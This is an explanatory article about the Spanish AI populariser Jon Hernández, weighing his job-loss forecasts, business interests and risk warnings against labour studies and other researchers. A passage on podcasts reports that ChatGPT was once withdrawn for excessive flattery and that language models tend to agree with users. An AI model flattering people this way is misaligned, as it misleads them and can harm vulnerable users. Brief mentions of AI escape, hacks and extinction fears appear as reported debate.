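# Jon Hernández on AI in Spanish broadcasting, podcasts and the press

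## Who Jon Hernández is and how he came to speak about AI

Jon Hernández is a Spanish *divulgador* (someone who explains a specialist subject to the general public) whose subject is artificial intelligence (AI). He has talked about AI on his own YouTube channel since 2023, and also in the press, on radio and television, and on other people's podcasts. Hosts tend to ask him what AI will do to jobs, how dangerous it is, and what ordinary people should do about either. He came to the subject from outside the field, as a photographer.

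### From photography to YouTube

In 2023, Hernández came across an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Time* and began to read about AI, according to *Hay que tener más miedo a perder el empleo*, an interview by Morales (2026) for the Argentine news site Infobae. About a year later he sold all his cameras. "It wasn't a voluntary change," he told Morales, though he hadn't felt he was running away either. His first plan was to use AI to take work from other photographers, and he now gives strangers similar advice, to pick up the tool before their competitors do.

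Morales gives no title for the article, but it is almost certainly Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which TIME published on 29 March 2023. Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was responding to an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. He argued that the letter asked for too little because the real danger is AI smarter than humans. He said that researchers know far more about making AI powerful than about making it safe, and that humanity would get no second attempt after a failure. He wanted international cooperation to shut down the development of powerful AI, as the Latin Times reported, and warned in the article's last lines that "everyone will die" without a shutdown.

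Many people who work on AI, in Spain and elsewhere, reject that thesis. In *Distracción, 'marketing' y cero responsabilidades*, published by the science news agency SINC, three Spanish academics say that talk of extinction serves as a smokescreen for the technology's real and immediate problems. They want the companies that build AI to bear direct legal liability.

Yudkowsky wanted work on AI to stop. Hernández took the warning seriously, but responded by opening a channel that reports on AI and shows people how to use it. The channel also covers warnings about AI. In *Los riesgos de la IA y el futuro del empleo*, another interview for Infobae, he told Hadad (2026) that in 2023 he was already passing on the views of scientists who thought AI development was moving too fast.

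By late October 2026 the channel had more than 800,000 subscribers, according to Morales. That number helps explain why producers invite him, but it is a poor measure of how many people watch a given video or agree with it. He also interviews researchers and executives on his own podcast. Sur's *La inteligencia que inquieta*, an essay on a Colombian site, discusses Hernández's conversation of 8 May 2026 with Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern deep learning. Academics now study channels of this kind. *YouTube Content Creators and AI Imaginaries* (2026), a study in *Communication & Society*, looks at how Spanish-language creators define AI for their viewers, on the premise that social media increasingly shape what the public thinks AI is.

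His first book, *La hostIA que viene*, came out with Editorial Planeta on 27 May 2026. The title combines *hostia*, which means a communion wafer and, in coarse everyday Spanish, a hard smack, with *IA*, the Spanish abbreviation for AI. It translates roughly as "the wallop that's coming". Planeta says in its press sheet that the book aims to give a clear and direct account of the world AI is creating, the benefits it will bring and the reasons to worry about the blow. The publisher's promotional claim that adapting to AI is no longer an advantage but an obligation is close to what Hernández says in interviews. Morales describes the book's central question as what will happen on the day an AI refuses to obey, which is close to the ideas of Yudkowsky that got Hernández started.

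### His work and his interest in the conclusion

Hernández has built a business around the channel, giving talks, teaching courses, and advising companies and professionals on adapting to AI. In June 2025 he had a twenty-minute slot in the main auditorium at Digital Enterprise Show's *DES 2025*, a business technology congress in Málaga, for a talk titled "How AI is changing the world and therefore your company". His speaker profile, Digital Enterprise Show's *Jon Hernández Vallve*, says that in two years he went from researching on his own to helping thousands of people and companies.

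Organisations also interview him for their own websites. In September 2026 he answered questions for the blog of Tecnalia, a Basque research and technology centre that works with companies, including on AI projects. In the interview, *El futuro no será de quien más sepa de inteligencia artificial*, he said that AI widens what people can attempt but hasn't suddenly made everyone a genius. Asked which abilities will always depend on human judgement, he was reluctant to name many, because AI keeps crossing the red lines people draw. Readers can learn what he thinks from such interviews, but the setting is friendly and interviewers are unlikely to press him.

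The largest product with his name on it is the AI *máster* he directs at BIG school, an online business school. The school's prospectus, *Plan de estudios Máster de inteligencia artificial* (2025), lists the course at more than 240 hours. It costs €1,997 in three instalments or €1,797 in a single payment. The school issues the certificate itself, so *máster* is best read as the school's name for the course. A student who also wants a certificate from the Universidad Isabel I applies at the end and pays another €121.

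The school aims the course first at people in "any cognitive job", then at recent graduates, programmers, entrepreneurs and complete beginners. Hernández, who directs it, repeatedly tells nearly the same people in interviews to learn AI or risk their jobs, and some of those who believe him will buy the course.

Hernández's business selling AI courses is a reason to check his claims more carefully, but it isn't evidence that he is wrong. The business doesn't seem to have produced his belief that people should learn to use AI, since by his own account he was worried about AI and had started using it before he had any courses to sell. It does give him a reason to keep that belief. Even if he is right that AI skills will matter, he seems most likely to exaggerate how soon they will matter and for how many people. People can also learn to use AI without paying for a course, including from his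 own free channel.

Hernández's arguments can be judged without knowing what he charges. In one that he put to Morales, he starts from the economist Jeremiah Dittmar's finding that cities that adopted the printing press early grew 60 per cent faster than others between 1500 and 1600. He concludes that people can adopt AI early with an advantage or late, when the tide drags them along. The finding is good support for the idea that places gain from moving first, but much weaker support for advice to an individual worker, because a city can grow while its copyists lose their trade.

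### What kind of authority he claims

Planeta's short biography calls Hernández one of the most influential voices on AI in the Spanish-speaking world. It says he likes to define himself as a "normal person" who saw early that AI would bring radical change and decided to train himself in it. He began explaining it to others in 2023 "almost by chance". He offers an early start, many hours with the tools, and a habit of using plain language. The biography doesn't mention a laboratory, a doctorate or a published paper.

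BIG school lists Hernández on its staff as a *divulgador* (populariser). He teaches ten of the units, alone or with others, including the welcome, the introductions to language models and to agents, and the lessons on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Octavian Kneupper teaches the units on coding agents and on running models locally, and a lawyer, Rodolfo Tesone, covers the law. A consultant, Mamen Blanco, teaches the unit on the labour market, a subject interviewers repeatedly ask Hernández about.

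Headlines are less careful, and many introduce him as an *experto en IA*. The public broadcaster RTVE used both labels, "divulgador y experto", on its page for an August 2026 radio episode, *'La hostIA que viene', obsolescencia programada y nanomáquinas en la sangre*. "Expert" is defensible if it means someone who knows the products well, but misleading if readers take it to mean someone who studies how the systems work inside or has data on employment. Hernández doesn't seem to want to study how the systems work. In Morales's paraphrase, he considers it a waste of time to understand why the technology works, because tomorrow it will work differently.

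How much weight Hernández's remarks deserve depends on their subject. He is a good witness to what AI programs have recently done on his own computer. His reports of what scientists fear are secondhand, so it is worth checking what the scientists said. The dates he predicts for future developments are his own guesses, which are better informed than most people's but don't come from a model or a survey.

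### The terms that come up in his interviews

A *language model* is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, so someone who pastes a confusing letter from the tax office into either one and asks for it in plain Spanish is using a language model.

An *AI agent* is a program that uses a language model and other tools to carry out a task over many steps without being instructed at each one. A language model asked about a weekend in Lisbon will suggest hotels, while an agent can also check the trains, compare prices and fill in the booking form. Hernández told Morales that nothing in his three years on the subject had surprised him more than the shift to agents, which he dates to December 2025. In the first weeks of 2026 he built his own agents with a program called OpenClaw and stopped using ChatGPT and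 Claude. He returned to them once they had added the same abilities.

*AGI*, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A chess program can beat anyone at chess but do nothing else, whereas a single AGI system could take over from a family's accountant, its solicitor and the children's maths tutor. People disagree about how much work counts as "most", so two speakers who give different dates for AGI may mean different things by the term.

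A *hallucination* is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. For example, a model might give the name, street and opening hours of a restaurant that does not exist, in the same confident tone it would use for a real one.

The last two terms, *capability* and *adoption*, matter most for following Hernández, because much of his argument about work depends on the gap between them. Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anybody uses it for that. His example for Tecnalia was an AI that reads dozens of sources, compares the options and writes a report on which software a firm should buy, a job that used to take hours, days or a whole team. Adoption is the actual use of AI by firms and workers, and it can lag capability by years. In Genbeta's *Jon Hernández, experto en IA* (2026), an article on a Spanish technology site, he points to companies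 that still don't use Excel and to delivery drivers who still ask for a signature on paper. He gives cost, company culture and the boss who is "a dinosaur" as possible reasons. A forecast about capability can come true on time while offices carry on as before, and several of his forecasts are hard to judge until it is clear which of the two he meant.

### Recordings, interviews and second-hand quotations

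His views reach the public in forms that deserve different amounts of trust. A full recording includes his exact words, the question that prompted them, and anything he said afterwards to soften them. It establishes what he said, but not whether he was right or still thinks so a year later.

An edited interview is good evidence of Hernández's positions but weaker evidence of his exact words, because whoever prepares it has to select and trim. Hadad's article contains questions and answers from an episode of Infobae's *La Fórmula Podcast*, and it refers readers to Spotify and YouTube for the whole conversation. Morales's article is further from a transcript because it mixes quotation with summary. The remark about wasting time on why the technology works appears there without quotation marks, so Hernández may have put it less bluntly.

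Second-hand quotations need the most care, as two from November 2026 show. Genbeta took a remark by Hernández from *La fórmula del éxito*, a podcast hosted by Uri Sabat (unrelated to Infobae's, despite the name). The headline quotes him as predicting that within two years "fluent handling of artificial intelligence will determine who keeps a job". The quotation in the article is harsher: whoever is not fluent in AI "will be out of the labour market". Only the article mentions that he was speaking about Spain and made an exception for jobs that don't involve a computer. Genbeta does link to the exact moment in the video, a little over two hours in, so readers can check the quotation.

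In the other case, the headline of *Jon Hernández, experto en IA* (2026), an article on the Argentine news site El Destape, has Hernández announcing that science will advance more in the next ten years than in the previous hundred. In the longer quotation further down, he attributes the idea to "very important scientists". He plainly finds it believable, and in the same article he says in his own voice that all diseases will be curable within ten years. But a reader who saw only the headline would think the forecast about scientific progress was his own.

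RTVE's summary of the 7 June 2026 radio episode *'La hostIA que viene', amigos de lo ajeno y un cinemista* announces an interview with the AI expert "Jon Fernández", but the fuller text underneath correctly gives his surname as Hernández. Another man, who is actually named Jon Fernández, recommends a video game in the same episode.

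## Press, radio and television interviews

### The one-year forecast

Hernández told the Spanish newspaper *20minutos* that in about a year AI would be able to replace any remote job, at the same quality as a human. *El Cronista*, an Argentine business newspaper, based an article on the interview and opened with a broader version of the forecast: "In 2026, any job with a computer could be replaced by AI." The interview therefore probably took place in 2025, and the time he allowed has more or less run out.

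Hernández cautioned that AI could not yet do anyone's job, and said interns would be affected first because companies usually give them the simple tasks that are easiest to automate. He also thought people would hesitate to trust AI with certain work, and said he would think twice before leaving his own children with a robot nanny. Childcare can't be done remotely, but the point also applies to office work. A client may want a human solicitor on a video call even if software could give the same advice.

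El Cronista's article conflates two claims. In one quotation, AI will be able to replace remote jobs; in another, such jobs "could disappear" in less than a year, including customer service, technical support, content writing and administrative work. The first claim is about capability, but the second also requires employers to buy the systems, trust them, reorganise around them, and cut staff instead of getting more work out of the people they have.

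According to the article, Hernández argues that the transition is inevitable if AI can work faster and without errors, because companies want efficiency and lower costs. Error-free work is a lot to expect. A firm that must pay someone to check the output saves less than it hoped, and may decide the change isn't worth the trouble this year.

The two versions of the capability claim also differ in scope. A clinic receptionist works at a computer all day but also deals with patients at the desk, so nobody could do that job from home. "Any remote job" is the narrower claim and the fairer one to test. El Cronista adds that the interview caused great concern in the technology sector and among people who depend on remote work, but doesn't name anyone who was concerned.

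### What AI can do with freelance work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in an October 2025 paper of the same name, comes close to testing the capability claim directly. It uses real projects that freelancers had completed for pay in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. The score is the percentage of projects that pass, with no partial credit for work that is nearly right.

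When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Taken literally, the forecast was wrong, because it covered "any remote job" and Fable 5.2 still fell short of the freelancer on nearly three projects in five. But the score had risen more than sixteenfold in just over a year, so anyone who concluded from the earlier 2.5% that AI would be no use for this kind of work in 2026 was also badly wrong.

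The 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can replace 41.3% of remote workers. A freelance project in the index comes with a clear brief and ends when the file is delivered, while an employee also has to find out what the client really wants, remember what went wrong last time, and deal with complaints. But the index is weighted towards design and multimedia, which involve awkward files and a lot of visual checking. It provides little evidence about customer service or routine administration, where AI may do better than in architecture.

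### What has happened to the jobs

Customer service was the first job on Hernández's list, and employment in it has fallen, though much more slowly than he suggested. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. AI chatbots spread over the same period, so AI is a plausible cause, but the timing doesn't show how much of the decline it explains. In the Philippines, contact centres and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry's own association, as The Straits Times reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026).

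His prediction about interns has held up better. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found something similar in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026). Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, with no discernible drop in total headcount. Companies can produce that pattern without dismissing anyone, by not replacing juniors who are promoted or leave.

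By contrast, PwC's *Barómetro Global de la IA en el Empleo 2026* (2026) reports that the number of entry-level roles in highly exposed jobs has held steady worldwide. PwC advises companies to redesign work and not merely automate tasks, and companies hire consultancies like PwC for such projects. Its finding and Stanford's could still both be right, because the number of junior roles can stay the same while more of them go to people over 25. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Something besides AI therefore seems to be reducing youth hiring, at least in Canada.

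Economists in Spain describe a slower and less uniform change than the one in the *20minutos* interview. Cabrales (2026), in *El impacto de la IA generativa en el trabajo y la educación*, argues that generative AI is reorganising tasks more than eliminating jobs. He writes that automation can raise or lower the experience a job requires, which can move wages and employment in unexpected directions. If software takes over the simple half of a bookkeeper's work, for example, the remaining half requires more experience, so beginners find it harder to get in, while experienced bookkeepers may earn more. If software takes over the difficult half, more people can do the job, and wages may fall even as employment grows.

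Cabrales also sees a bias towards seniority that could make it harder for junior workers to find work. This is close to what Hernández said about interns, but Cabrales does not forecast that remote work as a whole will soon disappear. He adds that the effects will depend on what people decide as well as on what the technology can do.

Rodríguez Fernández (2026) covers a much longer period in *Inteligencia artificial y mercado de trabajo en España*, estimating AI's effects on employment in Spain between 2025 and 2035. The estimates combine recent Spanish labour data with international estimates of each occupation's exposure to AI and experiments on how much AI raises productivity. Exposure measures what AI could affect, not how many people will lose their jobs. The ten-year period allows for the slow adoption Hernández describes when he talks about companies that still don't use Excel.

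Hernández's forecast was partly right. By late 2026 AI could do a substantial share of remote projects to a professional standard, but it could not do every remote job, and the jobs on his list did not disappear within a year. There are signs that young workers in exposed jobs are feeling the effects first. In November 2026 he set another deadline, giving workers two years to become fluent in AI, Genbeta reported.

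### *Cruce de cables* on Spanish public radio

Both of Hernández's confirmed radio appearances are on *Cruce de cables*, a technology programme on Radio Nacional de España, RTVE's radio service. The first aired on 7 June 2026, eleven days after his book came out. RTVE describes the book as a "clear and provocative" analysis of how AI is already changing employment, creativity and daily life.

The rest of the episode covered digital scams, anti-theft gadgets, volunteers who help older people manage online, and the inventor and film-maker José Val del Omar. Hernández was therefore reaching people who wanted practical help with technology, many of whom may never have looked for a YouTube channel about AI.

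The episode of 23 August also includes an interview with him about the book. RTVE adds education to the things AI is changing, and praises the book for using approachable language without losing rigour. The episode's other items are new: planned obsolescence, the progress of electric cars, and nanomachines, discussed through a Greg Bear novel. RTVE doesn't label the interview as a repeat, but it may be one, since both listings describe him as presenting the same book and August is a natural time to reuse a recording.

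Both descriptions are friendly, and neither mentions an objection to anything he says. Neither line-up includes an economist or AI researcher who might have disagreed with him about employment. That is normal for a book slot on a magazine programme, but it means the listings show his reach, but not how well his arguments stand up to questioning. The wrong surname in RTVE's June summary probably came from the programme's games contributor, who appears in both episodes.

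There is no confirmed television interview with Hernández.

### Advice for people of 20 and 45

In the *20minutos* interview, as El Cronista reports it, Hernández advised remote workers to train in areas that are harder to automate. He also told people to concentrate on abilities AI couldn't yet replicate, such as creativity, empathy and solving complex problems. By September 2026, in the Tecnalia interview, he was reluctant to name many abilities that would stay human. In his interview with Morales for Infobae, published on 27 October 2026, his main advice was to use AI before other people do. He seems to have lost confidence that any area of work is safe, which is reasonable given how fast the scores on freelance work rose in the meantime.

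Morales began by asking what someone of 20 and someone of 45 should do now. Hernández said the 20-year-old should prepare for change and not be held back by the "backpack" of what they had already invested. He was thinking of students who learned programming because adults told them it was the future. He said that they are right to be annoyed and that "we've screwed them", but that being angry won't help.

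This is good advice even if his forecasts are wrong. The years and fees spent on a degree are gone whatever the graduate does next, so they shouldn't decide the next step. The degree may still be useful. Someone who can program is better placed than most people to notice when an AI's code is wrong, and that ability may be worth keeping even if companies hire fewer beginners to write code.

Hernández told the 45-year-old not to look away and said that AI would affect even someone of 60, because "nobody is safe." He suggests that people ask how AI affects them and how they can benefit from it. His argument is weakest for the 60-year-old. A person five or six years from retirement, at a company that still wants signatures on paper, could easily leave before the change arrives. The advice is much stronger for the 45-year-old, who still has two decades to work.

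Hernández also warned employees who think they protect themselves by hiding AI from the boss. He told Morales that they are more likely to lose their jobs because the boss is an AI "denier" than because the boss is in favour of it. He expects layoffs to be concentrated in companies that failed to apply AI.

Hernández told Infobae that companies that adopt AI survive, while those that don't adopt it lay people off. This is in tension with his *20minutos* interview, in which he said companies adopt AI to cut costs and replace their own workers. Both can happen at once if one firm cuts its support team and undercuts a rival that then closes. But an employee deciding whether to show the boss a new tool needs to know which is more common, and Hernández offers no figures. His answer to Infobae also suits his business of selling AI training to companies.

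In the Infobae article, Morales presents Hernández sympathetically and lets him set out his case. According to the subheading, he finds Latin America more awake to AI than Europe, a comparison that will probably please Infobae's mostly Latin American readers.

### The printing press

Hernández correctly quotes Dittmar's 60% figure for cities with an early printing press. It comes from Dittmar's 2011 article *Information Technology and Economic Change*, in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. He compared the growth of European cities that had printers by 1500 with that of otherwise similar cities that did not.

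Dittmar found that the printing cities had no growth advantage before the press arrived, which counts against the objection that printers chose places that were already doing well. He also used the cities' distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked. The technology spread outwards from there, so distance affected how likely a city was to get a press early, for reasons unrelated to its prospects.

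This is good evidence that the press helped cities. But Dittmar measured population, and cities of that period grew largely by drawing people from elsewhere. If a scribe lost his living and left, and two young typesetters arrived from the countryside, the city grew even though the scribe was out of work. The 60% figure would be the same whether or not the people who lived there in 1450 had prospered.

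It isn't clear that the people who adopted the press benefited most from it. Gutenberg, the earliest adopter, lost his printing equipment in 1455 after his backer Johann Fust sued him over unpaid loans. Dittmar attributes much of the benefit to effects that spread through the city. For example, merchants who lived near a press could learn commercial arithmetic from a printed manual without ever operating the press themselves. Some workers may likewise benefit from AI because their employer or customers use it, while others may learn every new tool and still find that fewer people want to hire them.

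The comparison also leaves out competition among people who adopt AI. One photographer who learns AI can take work from those who haven't, which was Hernández's original plan for himself. Once most photographers have learned it, that advantage is gone, and if each can do twice as many jobs, there may be work for fewer of them. To support his advice, Hernández would need a study comparing workers who learned AI early with similar workers who didn't, and following both groups long enough to see who was still employed.

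## Long podcast interviews

Hernández can speak at much greater length on podcasts than in newspapers. His conversation with Uri Sabat runs to more than two hours, so he has time to make a forecast, qualify it and explain his reasoning. Many readers see only the few sentences that a news site quotes.

### Treating ChatGPT as a colleague

On the podcast *Roca Project*, Hernández said that most people use ChatGPT to look things up "as if it were Google", and he called this their biggest mistake. He doesn't consider language models the best source of facts because they hallucinate. El Cronista's write-up of the episode quotes him at length but leaves out the host's questions.

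Hernández wants people to stop thinking of AI as "a monkey tied to the desk" that gets the chores nobody else wants. He prefers to think of it as a colleague or even a co-founder, rather than the intern many people compare it to, because an intern takes orders. He says he gets the most value from AI when he tests ideas and brainstorms with it.

Suppose a physiotherapist in Zaragoza wants to raise her prices. If she uses ChatGPT like Google, she asks what physiotherapists there charge and gets the answer €45 a session. That figure might come from a real survey or from a clinic in another city, or it might be made up, and she can't tell which from the answer.

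If she follows Hernández's advice, she gives ChatGPT her price list and last year's bookings, says she is thinking of raising her price from €40 to €46, and asks what could go wrong. ChatGPT points out that a third of her patients pay with ten-session vouchers they bought at the old price, so the rise will bring in little extra money before spring. She decides to stop selling the vouchers in January. ChatGPT drafts a letter to her patients, and she rewrites it because it sounds like a letter from a bank.

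The second conversation goes better because she supplies the facts and can check the reasoning against a business she knows. ChatGPT can still hallucinate, so if it adds that the law requires thirty days' notice of a price rise, she has to look that up.

Some of this advice is out of date. ChatGPT can now search the web and link to what it finds, so looking things up is safer for anyone who opens the links. Hernández's own example for Tecnalia in September 2026 was an AI that searches for knowledge on a large scale, reading dozens of sources and writing a report. He also said on *Roca Project* that the point was not to delegate tasks to ChatGPT, but delegation is the purpose of an agent. He probably said this before he became convinced by agents at the end of 2025.

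He also told listeners to create "a relationship" with AI, and admitted that this sounds crazy. All his examples are about work, so he seems to mean a relationship like the one people have with a business partner. Someone could follow that advice and still refuse to use AI as a psychologist, because the two roles are so different.

A bigger problem is that language models tend to agree with their users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. Hernández says four eyes see more than two, but a second opinion only helps if it sometimes catches a mistake. The physiotherapist got a useful answer because she asked what could go wrong. If she had asked whether her plan was good, ChatGPT might well have praised it. The same tendency could harm a distressed person who wants confirmation that everyone hates them.

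### Two years to become fluent

Sabat hosts *La fórmula del éxito* ("The formula for success"), where Hernández gave Spanish workers two years to become fluent in AI. Genbeta reported the remark on 9 November 2026. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI can already do much of the work that people do at a computer.
2. Spanish companies are slow to adopt it, because of cost, habit or a boss who isn't interested.
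3. Many people therefore still have their jobs only because the boss knows even less about AI than they do. "If your boss knew what I know, he'd already have replaced you."
4. Within about two years, companies will catch up.
5. Anyone who isn't fluent in AI by then will be out of the labour market, unless the job doesn't involve a computer.

Hernández presents the slowness as good news, since it gives people time to learn. He thinks the deadline could be shorter in other countries.

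He gives good reasons why adoption is slow but, at least in Genbeta's account, none for why it should speed up so soon. Excel came out in 1985, so a company that still doesn't use it has held out for four decades. Invertia's *Cuando el futuro del trabajo se repite* (November 2025) predicts nearly the opposite, that in ten years people will probably work much as they do now. It points out that the internet also changed work more slowly than people expected, and that most workers were using AI for routine things such as summaries and emails. AI has improved enormously since then, but the article's argument is mostly about how slowly organisations change, and better models alone don't change how an organisation works.

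A deeper problem with Hernández's remark about the boss is that it assumes AI can replace workers who haven't learned to use it, but not those who have. If AI could already do the employee's job, learning to use it wouldn't save them. That skill protects people only in jobs that still need a person to direct the AI and check its work. Some jobs will be like that for a while, but he doesn't say which or for how long.

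Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, gives a better argument for the same advice. According to Infobae's *Ignorar la IA podría costar el empleo y la supervivencia profesional* (2026), Hilbert warned that people who ignore AI could lose their place in the labour market in as little as two or three years. But he had also searched US Labor Department data and found no profession that AI could replace entirely. If AI takes over only some of an accountant's tasks, an accountant who uses it well has an advantage over one who doesn't.

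If Hernández is right, the first signs in Spain will probably be in hiring. According to Mateos (2026) in the business newspaper *Expansión*, Spanish employers tend to let contracts run out or not hire the next junior rather than dismiss junior staff, and they give the work to a middle manager who uses AI. Mateos adds that automation is pushing technology consultancies to stop billing by the hour, which reduces demand for the juniors who used to work those hours. This supports the idea that first jobs will get harder to find, but an experienced employee with a permanent contract could keep their job for years after their skills are out of date.

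### Is an ignorant boss good or bad for you?

Hernández told Sabat that workers who know little about AI are lucky if their boss knows less. He told Morales that a boss who rejects AI is a greater danger to jobs than one who favours it. The Morales interview came out thirteen days before Genbeta's article.

The two statements are compatible if they cover different periods. An insurance broker whose boss ignores AI is safe this year, because nobody in the office is thinking of replacing her. But if a rival uses AI to offer the same policies for less, the firm may lose its clients and close five years from now, leaving her without a job.

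On this reading, both remarks can be right, but the two-year deadline is less convincing. At a firm that doesn't adopt AI, nobody loses a job in two years for lacking fluency in it. When the firm closes, the fluent employees lose their jobs too, although they may find new ones more easily. The deadline therefore makes most sense for people who are looking for work or whose employer is already adopting AI.

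### How the remark became a headline

On the podcast, Hernández said that people who aren't fluent in AI "will be out of the labour market". Genbeta softened this in its headline to the claim that fluency decides who keeps a job, and later in the article it paraphrases him as saying that people who aren't fluent will have a hard time getting hired.

The headline, the paraphrase and the quotation are different forecasts. A 50-year-old bookkeeper who never uses AI might still have her job in November 2028 but be unable to get hired anywhere else. The paraphrase would then be right about her, but the headline would be wrong, and so would the quotation, since she would still be working. Hernández may have meant any of the three, and anyone who wants to hold him to the forecast should start with the recording.

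Genbeta's article is more careful than its headline. Genbeta says the deadline is Hernández's personal forecast, and adds that the World Economic Forum expects technology to create jobs by 2030 as well as eliminate them. It also says that opening ChatGPT is no longer enough, because people need to choose suitable tasks, provide the right information and catch the errors. This explains "fluent" more usefully than anything the article quotes from Hernández.

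The Genbeta article does not include viewing figures, audience comments or Sabat's questions. It is good evidence that the remark spread beyond the podcast, but it does not show whether Sabat challenged it or whether listeners believed it.

### A technology nobody fully understands

In the *La Fórmula Podcast* interview that Infobae published in Argentina on 13 November 2026, Hadad began by asking why leading figures in AI had started to distance themselves from the technology and warn about it.

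Spanish broadcasters had been asking the same thing since September. Onda Cero's *Silvia Leal* (2026) traces the alarm to an Anthropic engineer who resigned and said AI had gone so far that it could kill everyone. *Un experto en IA explica en Onda Cero* (Portillo, 2026) reports that the heads of the main AI companies had also called for slower development.

Hernández replied that the subject had gone viral but wasn't new, since he was already reporting scientists' warnings in 2023. He is right that it wasn't new. The open letter asking for a six-month pause came out in March 2023, and *Mis derechos, mi futuro* (2026), a list of sources for a video by Fundación Cotec, a Spanish innovation foundation, lists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories. Such warnings go back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *Science* that people who give a task to a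 machine they can't easily interrupt had better be sure they have given it the right purpose.

Infobae took its headline from another of his claims: "We are creating a technology that we don't understand." This is true in an important sense, because nobody writes the rules that a finished language model follows, so nobody can simply look up why it gave a particular answer. Engineers do know how they build the model. They feed it huge amounts of text and adjust billions of numbers until its predictions improve.

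Onda Cero's *Esto no ha pasado 1x35* (2026), a podcast episode on machine learning, uses a horse called Hans to illustrate how a system can get the right answers for the wrong reasons. In Berlin in 1904, Hans seemed to do sums, tapping out the answers with his hoof, and a commission of experts found no trick. A psychologist then fitted him with blinkers and discovered that he had been picking up cues from the people around him. More than a century later, a team led by Klaus-Robert Müller, also in Berlin, examined a program that was good at recognising horses in photographs. Many of the horse pictures carried the same photo archive's tag, and the program had learned to look for the tag, so it would have failed on a horse picture without one.

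Researchers have since got better at looking inside language models. In May 2024 a team at Anthropic identified millions of patterns of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, many of which matched a recognisable concept. One became active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers artificially strengthened it, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They cautioned that they had found only a small part of what the model had learned.

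That is real progress, but knowing what the parts do is not enough to explain a decision. Someone could know the job of every employee in a bank and still not know why the bank refused a particular mortgage.

"We don't fully understand it" would therefore be more accurate than "we don't understand it". Hernández's warning is consistent with his telling Morales that it is a waste of time to learn why AI works, because that remark was about users. They don't need to understand the technology as long as somebody at the company providing it does.

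### A century of science in ten years

In El Destape's article, Hernández cites a forecast by unnamed scientists that science will advance more in the next ten years than in the last hundred.

He may have had Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis in mind. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the American programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that an end to disease was within reach, maybe within the next decade or so. Hernández's two forecasts closely match these, but it is only a guess that he got them from Amodei and Hassabis. Both men are scientists, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. They also run companies that benefit when people expect a lot from AI.

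Amodei's version is more limited than the one in El Destape's headline. It covers biology and medicine, and the five to ten years begin only once AI is far more powerful than when he wrote. It also compares AI's progress with what human biologists would have achieved in the coming century, not with what science achieved in the last one.

The forecast already looks believable for mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, as Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff recount in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). But while a computer can check a proof, the only way to find out whether a drug prevents dementia is to give it to people and wait to see who gets ill. AI can suggest better drugs and help choose the right patients for a trial, but a trial that needs ten years of follow-up will still take ten years.

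This makes Hernández's own claim that "in ten years we cure all diseases" much harder to believe than the general forecast about science. He then softens it to "cure them, treat them", which is a much weaker claim, since doctors can treat HIV very well but still can't routinely cure it. He is also right that humans are bad at dealing with exponential change, but exponential progress in AI doesn't guarantee exponential progress in everything that uses it.

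To show how quickly medicine can come to look barbaric, he says that doctors lobotomised people a hundred years ago. The date is about nine years out, since the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz introduced the operation in 1935. The example is still a good one, because Moniz won a Nobel Prize for the operation in 1949 and few doctors today would defend it.

### Spanish researchers who see the risks differently

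Ramon López de Mántaras, one of Spain's best-known AI researchers, appeared on Hernández's own podcast on 3 April 2025. According to Fundación Cotec, he insisted that AI is software and that "intelligence" is the wrong word for what it does, and he proposed "advanced information processors" instead. This was more than a year before Hernández's interview with Infobae, so López de Mántaras wasn't replying to what Hernández said there.

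Hernández deserves credit for inviting a guest who rejects the term "artificial intelligence". A more modest name might stop people from trusting a chatbot because it sounds clever. But the name doesn't determine how dangerous the systems are. If one breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital has the same problem whether the system is called an advanced information processor or an artificial intelligence.

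The three academics Agencia SINC interviewed were responding to talk of superintelligence and extinction in general, not to Hernández. They call such talk a smokescreen and want people to describe recent hacks by language models as "cybercrimes". Someone has to answer for a crime, and they think it should be the company that built the model. If a newspaper reports that "an AI escaped", readers may forget that a company built it, tested it and decided how closely to watch it.

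Cristian Canton, who leads AI research at Spain's national supercomputing centre and used to work on AI at Meta, wasn't answering Hernández either. In mid-September, during the scare and two months before the Infobae podcast, he said, "It's not going to kill us all" (del Castillo, 2026, *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta*). He thought it had been far too early to say otherwise, and said the real risk was misuse by people with bad intentions.

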